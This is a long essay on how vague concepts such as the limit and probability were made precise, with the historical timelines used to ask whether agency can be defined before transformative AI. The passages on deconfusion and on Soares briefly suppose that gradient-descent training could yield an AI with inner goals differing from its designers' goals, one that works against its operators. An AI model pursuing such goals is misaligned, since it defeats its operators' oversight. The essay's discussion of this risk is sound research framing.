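# How long it took to make vague concepts precise, and whether agency can be made precise before transformative AI

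## What it means to make a concept precise, and how to date it

AI alignment is the branch of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Some researchers in the field believe that it depends on a concept nobody has yet managed to define exactly: agency, the property of a system that pursues goals by acting on a model of its surroundings. A person has agency and a rock does not, but there is no agreed test for a thermostat, an ant colony or a chess program. These researchers would like an exact definition to exist before transformative AI does, that is, before AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. (Forecasters usually predict some narrower stand-in, such as the year in which machines can do most jobs as well as people.)

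History suggests that an exact concept of agency may take a long time to find. Mathematicians calculated with limits for about two centuries before they settled on a definition. Philosophers have disputed the definition of a cause since at least the eighteenth century. But logicians found an exact definition of computation within a decade of asking for it. If exact concepts usually take generations, an exact concept of agency may not arrive in time to help align AI. To judge whether it can, we need to know what counts as making a concept exact, and how to date that event in the same way for limits, causes and agents.

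### Explication

The usual starting point is explication, a procedure that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1950) described in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Explication replaces a more or less vague concept, the explicandum, with an exact one, the explicatum. The vague concept may come from everyday speech or from an earlier stage of a science.

Before anyone defined a concept, Carnap wanted them to make clear, with examples and informal remarks, which use of the word they had in mind. Someone who wants an account of "true" might say that she means it as in "true statement", not "true friend". Carnap complained that philosophers tend to skip this step and start answering at once when they ask what causality, life or justice is. Since the vague concept can't be stated exactly, neither can the problem of replacing it. Carnap concluded that an explication can be more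 or less satisfactory, but that it makes no sense to call it correct or incorrect.

Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most cases where they used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences. It should be exact, with explicit rules of use that connect it to a system of other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, by which he meant that it helps people state many general truths, which are laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. And it should be as simple as the other three criteria allow.

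Carnap's example of the fish shows how these criteria can conflict. In its prescientific sense, "fish" meant roughly an animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which Carnap labelled "piscis", covering cold-blooded vertebrates that breathe through gills. Carnap held that the zoologists had changed a rule of language, not refuted an old belief about whales, since the old word did apply to whales. They could have written an equally exact rule that included whales, but they gave up some similarity to the old concept to get a more fruitful one. Animals that live in water have little else in common, whereas cold-blooded gill-breathers share many properties, so zoologists can say much more about all of them. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, stresses that a vague concept may therefore have several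 adequate replacements, none of them uniquely right.

Temperature is the other standard example. Carnap supposed that language once had only words that sort things, such as "hot", "warm" and "cold", that the comparison "warmer" came later but still before any science of heat, and that physicists then added a number. Things that feel warmer than others usually do have a higher temperature. But suppose a man walks into a mildly heated room twice, first from an overheated room and then from the cold. The room may feel warmer the second time even if the thermometer reads the same or slightly lower. Nobody treats this as evidence against thermometers. The man says he thought the room was warmer but was mistaken, and he is then using "warmer" in the physicist's sense.

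Temperature also appears in many laws, and Carnap thought this mattered more than the existence of thermometers. If people could measure temperature but had never found an important law that contained it, they would have abandoned the concept. He remarked that psychologists had abandoned some of their own quantities, which they had defined by precise tests but could not connect to anything else. So an exact definition of agency would be of little use on its own. Writing one is easy, but finding one that implies something about the systems people want to understand is difficult.

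### Does replacing a concept change the subject?

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson made the best-known objection to explication in 1963, when he wrote that to replace an ordinary concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject". He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, reconstructs the argument behind the joke. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Warm and cold exclude each other, and there seems to be no reason to say that only Jessica or only Luke is wrong. It seems to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold, which is hard to believe. If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature", the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer can settle the temperature and at least one of the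 two has misjudged it. But this doesn't explain what was wrong with the original argument about warmth or why it looked sound, and Strawson held that a philosophical problem remains unsolved until someone explains both. He allowed that a replacement closer to the ordinary concept could help, but he thought the help would come from the remarks connecting the new concept with the old one.

Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes but crude for most of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a specialised cutting instrument, and no one accuses him of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife properly. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, agrees with Carnap about the value of the method but finds this reply inadequate. He objects that the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives,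 whereas Strawson's philosopher does have a question about ordinary language.

Maher's own defence is that we can test a doubtful sentence of ordinary language by building exact counterparts of its concepts and finding out whether the exact version is true. The attempt often exposes an ambiguity in the original. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones well elsewhere, the answer probably carries over. We can also translate the proof back into ordinary words and check whether it still convinces. Pinder points out that this procedure keeps both concepts in use, so it does not address Strawson's complaint about outright replacement. That seems right, and it leaves a smaller disagreement than the pocketknife comparison suggests. Replacing an old concept does not by itself answer a question about it, but replacement together with a careful account of how the two concepts are related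 sometimes can.

Carnap's own work on confirmation, the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, is a case where it did. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains. Carnap separated two meanings of confirmation. In what follows, P(H | E) is the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E.

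- E confirms H absolutely if P(H | E) exceeds some fixed threshold.
- E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) > P(H), so that the evidence has raised the probability.

Evidence that lowers a hypothesis's probability from 0.99 to 0.95 counts against it in the incremental sense, but the hypothesis is still confirmed in the absolute sense if the threshold is 0.9. Some of Hempel's assumptions are plausible for the absolute sense and others for the incremental sense, and the absurd conclusion follows only if one mixes them. Separating the two senses removes the paradox and explains why each assumption had looked true, which is what Strawson wanted from a solution.

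The objection matters in practice for agency. Like the bacteriologist, an engineer who wants a theorem about AI systems needs a tool and may not care about the everyday word. But her theorem will be about the exact concept, and the danger that worries people involves agents in the vague sense. If a system doesn't meet her definition of an agent and works against its operators anyway, her theorem doesn't apply to it.

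### Deconfusion

Alignment researchers call progress on unclear ideas "deconfusion". Nate Soares (2018) defined it, in a research update for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides of the equation. By twenty he no longer had such thoughts, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out since 1700. He said he was no better a mathematician than the best of 1700, but that people can pass clarity on to one another.

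Deconfusion led to an exact theory of infinity, but it does not have to end in one. Soares recalled that in 1998 conversations about the risks of AI often went in circles, with serious people objecting that the economy was already superintelligent or that one could just unplug the machine. Later, he said, a fourteen-year-old could skip all of that by reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its arguments and distinctions were useful without a formula. Deconfusion can also be partial. MIRI's logical induction is a mathematical method for assigning sensible probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved. Soares said that it left its inventors only a little less confused about such reasoning.

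Explication, like deconfusion, can be done without a formula. Brun notes that Carnap never required a formal language, and the zoologist's definition of a fish is in plain words. But an explication does need explicit rules for a new concept and a theoretical setting in which people use it in place of the old one, and deconfusion can happen without either. Demski (2021), in *Deconfusion*, records a narrow use of the word, for a branch of alignment research, and a broad use that applies to any topic. This looseness makes deconfusion harder to date. Soares admitted that, for the time being, people had to recognise it mostly by abstract argument, with few demonstrations. An outsider can look up when a definition appeared, but has no comparable way to find the year in which a community stopped talking nonsense about a topic.

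In the same update, Soares argued for making concepts like agency precise before powerful AI exists. He argued that AI smarter than people will exert enormous optimisation forces on the world, and that the stronger the forces, the more precisely researchers have to aim them. He could not explain "optimisation" or "aiming" without risking nonsense, yet people could build such a system without understanding these words. Evolution produced human brains with no model of what it was doing, and the brains came to pursue things that only correlated with reproductive success, which is why people eat ice cream and use birth control. Training by gradient descent, which adjusts a network little by little to improve its score, might likewise produce a system whose inner goals differ from the ones its designers trained it towards. Some of the danger arises only when a system reasons about the real world,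 which the Go program AlphaGo does not do. Soares could not say exactly what reasoning about the real world means, or why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as a representation of reality when a chessboard does not.

The argument makes it believable that AI can arrive before the concepts are made precise, but it gives weaker support for the claim that safety requires precise concepts. Carnap observed that people had used arithmetic successfully, and to some degree systematically, for thousands of years before anyone gave an exact account of what number words mean. A defender of Soares could answer that arithmetic left plenty of room for trial and error, and that a powerful system with the wrong goals might not. Much of the disagreement over this research is about whether such a system would leave that room. Soares was also recruiting for MIRI, and he expected most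 people outside it to see no practical interest in its new work.

### Five markers and two intervals

To compare the histories of different concepts one needs the same events in each. Five will do:

- First systematic treatment: the earliest work that takes the notion as a subject and reasons about it in general, and that the people who later defined the notion would recognise as dealing with the same thing.
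- First working method: the earliest procedure that let other people get right answers, whether or not anyone could say why it worked.
- First public demand for a definition: the earliest published complaint or problem to the effect that the notion lacks an exact definition and needs one.
- Accepted formalism: the exact definition that researchers and textbooks in the field treat as standard, dated by the year in which its author published it.
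- General adoption: the time by which the field uses that definition as a matter of course.

Both intervals end at the accepted formalism. The long interval starts at the first systematic treatment, and the short one at the first public demand. Neither includes the working method or general adoption, but both of those matter for AI. A working method might be enough for engineers who never see a definition, and a definition can't help engineers until it reaches them, which could take thirty years.

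Carnap would not have accepted every such formalism as an explication. Giuseppe Peano's axioms for arithmetic use the terms "zero", "number" and "successor" without fixing what they mean, and infinitely many different structures satisfy them. Gottlob Frege defined the number words in terms of logic, and Carnap thought that only a system like Frege's lets one work out what would make it true that a person has five fingers on her right hand. He criticised writers on probability who mistook a bare set of axioms for an explication. The fourth marker does not depend on this distinction, because a historian can check which definition a field's textbooks use, but people can argue endlessly about whether that definition captures the old idea. The marker can only be applied in hindsight, so the definition of agency that later textbooks adopt may already be in print without anyone being able to tell.

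The word "planet" shows how much the interval depends on the starting date. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, the word had no binding definition until 2006, when the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to be nearly round and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto failed the last condition. The astronomer Ptolemy gave a general theory of the planets around the year 150, with tables for predicting their positions, and counting from him gives about 1,850 years. But his planets included the Sun and the Moon and left out the Earth. Copernicus, in 1543, was the first to set out in detail a system in which the planets circle the Sun, and the 2006 definition is of that kind of planet. The rule therefore prescribes counting from Copernicus, which gives 463 years.

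The interval is much shorter if it starts with the demand for a definition. Astronomers announced Eris, an icy body then thought to be larger than Pluto, in July 2005, and the definition of a planet followed thirteen months later. But they had already argued publicly over Pluto's status in 1999, and counting from that dispute gives seven years. Depending on the starting date, a historian can therefore report that astronomers took one year, seven years, nearly five centuries or more than eighteen centuries to say what a planet is.

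## Calculus, 1666 to 1872

Calculus is the mathematics of rates of change and of areas. Isaac Newton described a general method in a tract of October 1666 that he did not publish. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz reached the same results independently and published his version in 1684. Most of the trouble in defining the basic notions of calculus came from the limit, the value that a changing quantity approaches.

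### Dividing by a quantity and then discarding it

Suppose the side of a square is growing, and we want to know how fast the area grows with it. If the side is x, the area is x². Lengthen the side by a small amount h, and the square gains two strips, each x long and h wide, plus a corner of area h²:

(x + h)² − x² = 2xh + h²

Dividing by h gives the growth in area per unit of growth in the side, which is 2x + h. If h then vanishes, the ratio becomes 2x. When the side is 3, the ratio is 6.1 for h = 0.1 and 6.01 for h = 0.01, so 6 looks right. Mathematicians now call 2x the derivative of x².

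Newton thought of x as flowing in time, called its speed of flow a "fluxion", and let the increment vanish at the end. Leibniz took the increment to be infinitely small, wrote it dx, and dropped dx² because it was infinitely smaller than 2x dx. Judith Grabiner's *Who Gave You the Epsilon?* (1983) stresses that both men also devised notations that made the method easy to use, and saw that finding rates and finding areas are inverse operations. Their successors solved the equations of the vibrating string and of the solar system, and rewrote mechanics using calculus.

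They were bold about it. In the 1730s Leonhard Euler wanted the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, in which each term is one over a square number. He knew a rule about polynomials: if the constant term is 1, the reciprocals of the roots add up to the coefficient of the next term with its sign changed. He also knew that sin x equals the infinite series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …. Dividing by x and writing u for x² gives

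1 − u/6 + u²/120 − … = 0

This equation has the roots π², 4π², 9π² and so on, because those are the values of u at which the sine is zero. Euler applied the polynomial rule as if the series were a very long polynomial, and got 1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + … = 1/6. Multiplying by π² gives the sum he wanted, π²/6, or about 1.645. He had no general reason to think that the rule held for infinite series, but anyone could check the answer by adding up enough terms. Grabiner thinks it unfair to criticise such arguments for lack of rigour, since Euler made important discoveries without it and could often verify them.

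### Berkeley's objection

In *The Analyst* (1734), the philosopher George Berkeley attacked the step in which h disappears. He addressed the book to an "infidel mathematician" and wanted to show that people who scoffed at religious mysteries accepted worse ones in their own work.

We have to assume that h is not zero to divide by it, but we then assume that it is zero to get from 2x + h to 2x. Berkeley argued that the second assumption destroys the first, along with everything we derived from it, including the 2x. If h had been zero from the start, the area would not have grown and there would have been nothing to divide. He called the vanishing increments "ghosts of departed quantities".

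Berkeley found a similar manoeuvre in Newton's calculation of how much a rectangle's area increases when its sides, A and B, grow by a and b. The obvious method is to subtract AB from (A + a)(B + b), which leaves aB + bA + ab. Newton wanted the answer without ab, so he instead took a rectangle with each side half an increment longer and subtracted one with each side half an increment shorter, which cancels that term. Berkeley remarked that the motive for this was very obvious, but that a legitimate reason was much less obvious.

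Berkeley accepted the results of calculus and said that he objected only to the "Logic and Method". He argued that bad reasoning could keep reaching the truth because two errors cancel. For example, the tangent to the curve y = x² at x = 1 meets the horizontal axis 0.5 to the left of x = 1. The mathematician starts from a line that cuts the curve at x = 1 and at a second point, say x = 1.1. This line meets the axis 1/2.1, or about 0.476, to the left of x = 1. Treating it as the tangent makes the distance too small, and dropping the 0.1 from 2.1 then increases the distance by exactly the right amount. Berkeley concluded that the results must be true because of some other principle, which the mathematicians might never have thought of.

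He was right about that, since the missing principle was the limit. Grabiner points out that an adequate reply required understanding that an equation between limits is shorthand for a sequence of inequalities, and that no eighteenth-century mathematician fully understood this. Several leading mathematicians knew of Berkeley's attack, but only Colin Maclaurin spent much time on foundations because of it.

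### From d'Alembert to Cauchy

Newton had come close to the idea. He described the final ratio as a limit that the changing ratios approach "nearer than by any given difference" but never go beyond. This description excludes a quantity that swings from one side of its limit to the other. Newton also never turned it into algebra that could be used in a proof. In the 1750s, Jean d'Alembert argued in the French *Encyclopédie* that calculus should rest on limits, but he hardly used the definition of a limit that he gave.

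In 1784 the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange and his colleagues at the Berlin Academy offered a prize for work on the problem. According to AFSU's *Simon A. L. Huilier* (2024), they began the announcement by admitting that mathematicians constantly used infinite magnitudes even though the term might be contradictory. They asked how mathematicians had nevertheless deduced so many truths. According to Biacino (2024), they also wanted a truly mathematical notion to replace the infinite without making research too difficult or too long.

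The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier won in 1786 with an essay based on limits. MacTutor's *Simon Antoine Jean Lhuilier* credits him with the notation "lim" and with being the first to let a quantity approach its limit from both sides. Much of the essay would look familiar to a modern student. But Lagrange was not satisfied with it, and it had little success.

Lagrange preferred to do without limits. He believed that any function could be expanded in powers of h, except perhaps at isolated points:

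f(x + h) = f(x) + h·f′(x) + further terms in h², h³ and so on

Lagrange then defined the derivative f′(x) as the coefficient of h in the expansion. For x² the expansion is x² + 2x·h + h², so the derivative is 2x, and no quantity has to vanish. But not every function has such an expansion, and an infinite expansion is of no use until one knows whether it converges, meaning that its partial sums approach a limit. In the 1820s Augustin-Louis Cauchy produced a function that is zero only at x = 0 but whose expansion there has only zero terms. Even so, Lagrange used inequalities to prove many theorems from his definition, and Cauchy kept most of the proofs.

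The prize did not produce a definition, but it helped revive interest in the subject. Grabiner gives several other reasons for the revival. Some mathematicians had begun to feel that the old methods were running out, and as early as 1772 Lagrange wrote to d'Alembert that higher mathematics was becoming decadent. Mathematicians who had lived on royal patronage also began teaching engineers and scientists, first in military schools and then at the École Polytechnique, founded in Paris by the French revolutionary government. To explain derivatives to their students, they needed to say what a derivative was. Lagrange first worked on foundations while teaching at Turin, and he wrote his two main books on them while lecturing at the École Polytechnique.

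The Bohemian priest Bernard Bolzano gave essentially the modern definition of a continuous function in 1817, but hardly anyone read him before the 1860s. Cauchy was teaching at the École Polytechnique when he published his *Cours d'analyse* in 1821. He defined the limit in words, as a fixed value that a variable approaches until it differs from it "by as little as desired". He then translated the words into inequalities whenever he had to prove something. For the derivative, his translation amounts to this:

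*For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever h is not zero and lies between −δ and δ, the ratio (f(x + h) − f(x))/h differs from f′(x) by less than ε.*

Applied to x², the epsilon-delta definition answers Berkeley's objection. The ratio is 2x + h, which differs from 2x by exactly the size of h, so we can choose δ equal to ε. The argument never sets h to zero or discards it. The derivative 2x is the one number that the ratio gets as close to as we like when h is small enough, though the ratio never equals it.

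D'Alembert also had a definition. Grabiner (1978), in *The Origins of Cauchy's Theory of the Derivative*, emphasises that Cauchy's innovation was to use his to prove theorems. His techniques came largely from eighteenth-century work on approximation. D'Alembert had calculated how large the error could be if one stopped a certain series after n terms. Cauchy reversed the question and asked how many terms would bring the error below a given ε, which probably stands for *erreur*. So mathematicians developed the tools for Cauchy's definition during the long period when they worked without one.

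### A theorem that failed

In Grabiner's account, eighteenth-century mathematicians made few mistakes partly because they worked mostly with functions that arose from physics and with series made of powers of x, which behave well. Joseph Fourier's book on heat, published in 1822, brought in series of a different kind, such as a·sin x + b·sin 2x + c·sin 3x + …. Every term in such a series is a smooth wave, but the sum can have sudden jumps.

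This was a problem for one of the theorems in the *Cours d'analyse*. Cauchy claimed that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is continuous. Write s(x) for the whole sum, sₙ(x) for the sum of the first n terms and rₙ(x) for the remainder. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The partial sum sₙ adds up finitely many continuous functions, so it changes very little when x changes very little.
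2. The series converges, so for large n the remainder rₙ is tiny, both at x and at a point nearby.
3. Since s = sₙ + rₙ, the whole sum also changes very little.

The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel admired the book. In *Untersuchungen über die Reihe*, his 1826 paper on the binomial series, he recommended it to anyone who loves rigour. He also complained that mathematicians had rigorously established very few theorems about infinite series, because they handled them as if they were finite. But in the same paper he remarked that Cauchy's theorem "suffers exceptions", and gave the example

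sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

For x between −π and π the sum is x/2, so it approaches π/2 as x approaches π. At π every term is zero, so the sum is zero. Just beyond π the sum is close to −π/2. The sum is therefore discontinuous at π, even though every term is continuous and the series converges everywhere.

The mistake is in the second step. How many terms we need may depend on x. As the nearby point moves closer to x, the number of terms needed there may grow without bound, and then no single n is large enough for all the nearby points. Cauchy himself showed this in 1853 with the similar series sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, whose sum jumps at x = 0. At 0 the remainder is always zero. At the point x = 1/n the remainder after n terms is

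sin((n+1)/n)/(n+1) + sin((n+2)/n)/(n+2) + …

For large n this is nearly the area under the curve (sin t)/t from t = 1 onwards, which is about 0.62. However many terms we add, the sum is still wrong by about 0.62 at some point close to 0.

The repair depends on a distinction that Cauchy's wording in 1821 had not made:

- A series converges pointwise if, for every x and every ε > 0, there is an N such that the remainder at x is smaller than ε after any n > N terms. A different x may need a different N.
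- A series converges uniformly if, for every ε > 0, there is a single N that works for every x at once.

The argument works if the convergence is uniform. Some n then makes the remainder less than ε/3 everywhere, and a small enough change in x changes sₙ by less than ε/3, so the sum s changes by less than ε. Karl Weierstrass made the distinction a standard part of analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus, in his lectures at Berlin in the second half of the century.

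According to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021), Cauchy said nothing about his theorem for decades before publishing a revised version in 1853. The revision required the sum of the terms from n onwards to become "always" infinitely small for infinitely large n. Many historians take this to mean uniform convergence. In *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017), Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues object that Cauchy did not mention a single N that works for every x. They read "always" as covering infinitely small values of x as well as ordinary ones, which would explain why he tested the point 1/n. Historians also disagree about whether he was correcting his theorem or only clarifying it, and the language of 1821 was not exact enough to settle which theorem he had meant.

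### The real numbers

Cauchy also assumed without proof that an increasing sequence that never passes some bound must have a limit. This is false if fractions are the only numbers allowed. For example, the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … keeps increasing and stays below 1.5, but it approaches the square root of 2, which is not a fraction. Mathematicians needed an exact account of the numbers that fractions leave out, and in 1872 they published two that became standard.

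Richard Dedekind identified each real number with a division of all the fractions into two classes, with every member of the lower class smaller than every member of the upper. For the square root of 2, the upper class holds the positive fractions whose square is greater than 2, and the lower class holds the rest. Georg Cantor represented real numbers by sequences of fractions whose terms eventually come as close together as one likes. Two such sequences stand for the same number if the difference between them shrinks to zero. With either construction, mathematicians could prove what Cauchy had assumed. Also in 1872, Eduard Heine drew on Cantor and on Weierstrass's lectures to publish the definitions of limit and continuity in the form that students now learn.

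### Dates

In *The Changing Concept of Change* (1983), Grabiner writes that people first used the derivative, then discovered it, then explored and developed it, and only then defined it. Pierre de Fermat had used derivatives for particular problems before Newton was born, but Newton gave the first general treatment in a 1666 tract, so the long interval starts then. The same tract contains the first working method. The accepted formalism arrived in 1872, which makes the long interval 206 years.

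The start of the short interval is debatable. Counting from 1784, when the Berlin Academy asked for a definition in its prize question, gives 88 years. Counting from Berkeley's complaint, fifty years earlier, gives 138, but Berkeley was not asking for a definition and doubted that anyone could form a clear conception of a fluxion at all.

The year 1872 fits the marker better than 1821, though there is a case for the earlier date. Grabiner credits Cauchy with the modern approach to calculus, except for a few hidden assumptions about uniformity and the real numbers. But one of those assumptions led to a false theorem, and the definition in use today relies on real numbers, which nobody had defined in 1821. Ending in 1821 would make the long interval 155 years and the short one 37.

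Adoption took longer. In 1908 the German mathematician Felix Klein wrote that the scientific mathematics of his day rested on the work of Weierstrass and his followers. He added that no one had yet made the rival approach, based on infinitely small quantities, succeed. Abraham Robinson did so in 1961, so an accepted formalism need not be the only possible one.

### What the missing exactness cost

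The lack of an exact definition did surprisingly little harm in the first century and a half of calculus. People could check their results by comparing a predicted orbit with the sky, or by adding up a few hundred terms of a series. Mathematicians did their best-known work of the eighteenth century without an exact definition, and it would have been a mistake to demand in 1734 that they stop until they had one.

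Mathematicians made errors when they moved beyond familiar problems. Even Cauchy, the most careful author of his time, published a false theorem in a textbook about rigour, because his definition of convergence did not distinguish an N that can depend on x from a single N that works for every x. Abel published an exception five years later, and Cauchy published a corrected statement 32 years after the original.

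Some questions were also hard to ask properly. In 1820 Siméon Denis Poisson tried to prove that reversing differentiation gives the same integral as taking the limit of sums of thin strips. His proof covered only strips of equal width. For unequal strips, he argued that the area under the curve must be the same however one divides it. Cauchy saw that this needed a proof, and that one first had to show that the integral existed. He defined the integral as the limit of the sums and proved that, for a continuous function, the sums approach a single value, although he assumed without noticing that the function was uniformly continuous.

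## Probability, 1654 to 1933

Mathematicians could calculate chances by 1654, but they had no accepted definition of probability until 1933. The 1933 definition depends on measure theory, a general theory of length, area and volume that grew out of nineteenth-century analysis. However, the lack of measure theory may not explain most of the 279-year delay.

### Dividing the stakes

Suppose two players stake 32 gold pistoles each, and the first to win three games takes all 64. If they have to stop when one has won two games and the other has won one, how should they divide the money? In 1494 the Italian friar Luca Pacioli proposed dividing the stakes in proportion to the games each player had won, which would give the leader about 43 pistoles. The Chevalier de Méré, a gambler, put the problem to Blaise Pascal, who discussed it with Pierre de Fermat in the summer of 1654. Richard Pulskamp translated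 their letters in Pascal and Fermat's *Correspondence on the Problem of Points* (2009).

Pascal imagined that the players played one more game. If the leader wins it, he gets all 64 pistoles. If he loses it, the score is level and each player takes back his 32. So the leader is sure of 32, and the other 32 are as likely to go to him as to his opponent. He should therefore get 32 + 16 = 48.

Pascal could then work backwards, valuing each position as the average of the two that can follow it. A player who leads by two games to none will have either 64 or 48 after the next game, so his position is worth 56. A player who leads by one game to none will have either 56 or 32, so his position is worth 44. The method works for a match of any length.

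Fermat counted cases instead. A player who leads by one game to none needs two more wins and his opponent needs three, so four more games must settle the match. Those games can turn out in 16 ways, and in 11 of them the leader wins at least two games. His share is 11/16 of 64, again 44. The mathematician Gilles de Roberval objected that the players would often stop before the fourth game. Pascal replied that playing the extra games could not change the winner, because the two players cannot both reach their targets in four games.

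Neither man defined probability in these letters. They assumed that each player was equally likely to win a game, and asked what division was fair. Christiaan Huygens did much the same in 1657, in a short treatise built on the principle that an equal chance of getting a or b is worth (a + b)/2. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *The Emergence of Probability* (1975) that the modern concept appeared only around this time, and that from the start it covered both how strongly evidence supports a belief and how often something happens in repeated trials.

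### Equally likely cases

Jacob Bernoulli, in a book that appeared in 1713, eight years after his death, and Abraham de Moivre, in 1718, defined the probability of an event as a fraction. It is the number of equally likely cases in which the event happens, divided by the number of all the equally likely cases. De Moivre derived two rules by counting:

- If A and B cannot both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the probability of A plus the probability of B.
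- The probability that both A and B happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability that B has if A happens.

The second rule resolves a puzzle that, according to Pascal, led de Méré to declare that arithmetic contradicted itself. It pays to bet on at least one six in four throws of a die, but not on at least one double six in 24 throws of two dice, even though the ratio of throws to possible outcomes is the same (4 to 6 and 24 to 36). The chance of getting no six in four throws is (5/6)⁴, or about 0.48, while the chance of getting no double six in 24 throws is (35/36)²⁴, or about 0.51.

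The definition's weak point is the phrase "equally likely", which seems to assume the notion it should explain. In 1812, Pierre-Simon Laplace called cases equally possible when nothing leads us to expect one of them more than another. This avoids the circularity but makes probability depend on ignorance. If a die is secretly loaded, the probability of a six is 1/6 until we find out, and then the definition no longer applies because the faces are not equally likely.

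Bernoulli had partly resolved this difficulty. He proved that in a long enough series of independent trials, the frequency of an event will very probably be close to its probability. An insurer can therefore estimate the chance that a man of fifty will die within a year from records of deaths. But the theorem cannot define probability, because it is itself stated in terms of probability. To get a prediction from it, one must also assume that very improbable events do not happen, and mathematicians disagreed about whether that assumption was justified. In *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, the main history of the later period, Shafer and Vovk (2003) credit the classical definition with basic mathematics that takes only a few words to explain, and note that with this assumption it can be applied to the world.

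### Bertrand's chord

If there are infinitely many cases, we cannot count them. Nineteenth-century mathematicians compared lengths, areas or volumes instead. In a textbook of 1889, Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. For a circle of radius 1, this means that the chord passes within 1/2 of the centre. Here are three ways to draw it:

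- Choose both ends at random on the circumference. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is long enough only if the second end falls on the arc opposite. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a direction, and then choose the chord's distance from the centre at random between 0 and 1. The distance must be less than 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.
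- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. It must fall within a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats equal lengths or equal areas as equally likely. We can't use Laplace's test to choose between them, because we have no more reason to expect one kind of even distribution than another.

In a similar puzzle, Bertrand asked how likely two points chosen at random on a sphere are to lie within ten minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) of each other. The share of the sphere's area within that distance of the first point is about 2 in a million. But we can also draw the great circle through both points and divide it into 2,160 arcs of ten minutes, two of which touch the first point. That gives 2/2160, more than 400 times as much. Bertrand thought both answers equally good and the question ill posed.

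Émile Borel showed in 1909 that only the smaller answer is right. Great circles through a point spread out like meridians leaving a pole, so a narrow bundle of them is wider 90 degrees away than close by, and the second point is more likely to lie there. Good mathematicians could resolve this puzzle, but they needed a special argument. Shafer and Vovk count the confusion over Bertrand's paradoxes as one source of dissatisfaction with the classical theory.

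### A demand and a tool

David Hilbert presented a list of open problems to mathematicians in Paris on 8 August 1900, in a lecture published in English as *Mathematical Problems* (1902). In the sixth problem, he asked for axioms, like those of geometry, for the parts of physics in which mathematics was already important, and he put probability and mechanics first. He cited Georg Bohlmann, who had labelled de Moivre's two rules axioms instead of theorems in lectures on life insurance. According to *Hilbert's 6th Problem and Bohlmann's "Grundbegriffe"* (2026), Hilbert posed the problem mainly because the word "probability" had no mathematical meaning.

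The early answers were flawed. In 1904, Rudolf Laemmel stated the multiplication rule only for independent events and did not explain what independence was. Ugo Broggi, who wrote his dissertation under Hilbert in 1907, wrongly claimed to prove that if the addition rule holds for two mutually exclusive events, it also holds for an infinite sequence of them. One counterexample is the share of the whole numbers that belong to a given set, which is 1/2 for the even numbers and 1/3 for the multiples of three. These shares add up properly for two sets with no number in common, but each single number has a share of zero, and all the single numbers together have a share of 1.

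Mathematicians needed the endless version, called countable additivity, to discuss events such as a coin's eventually landing heads. They already had a theory of length in which it held. In the 1890s Borel had measured complicated sets of points by covering them with an endless list of intervals. For example, we can list the fractions between 0 and 1 and cover the first with an interval of length 0.01/2, the second with one of length 0.01/4, the third with one of length 0.01/8, and so on. Together the intervals cover a length of at most 0.01. We could replace 0.01 with any smaller positive number, so the fractions have length zero. Henri Lebesgue used Borel's idea in a new theory of integration, published in full in 1902.

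Borel applied this to chance in 1905, pointing out that a point picked at random on a line segment has probability zero of being a fraction. In 1909 he treated the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 as an endless series of coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The numbers that begin with heads fill half the segment, those that begin with heads and then tails fill a quarter, and in general the length of a set is the probability of the corresponding event. Borel claimed that the numbers whose digits are half ones in the long run have total length 1, which means that an endless series of tosses has probability one of settling down to half heads. His proof had gaps, and he avoided measure theory because he was unwilling to assume countable additivity for probability. Others soon supplied rigorous proofs.

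Two more steps made the theory general enough for any kind of random event. In 1915 Maurice Fréchet noticed that most of the reasoning about integrals applied beyond points in space, to any set whose parts had countably additive sizes, even a set of curves or functions. In 1930 Otton Nikodym extended a theorem of Lebesgue's to such sets, and Kolmogorov would need this result for conditional probability.

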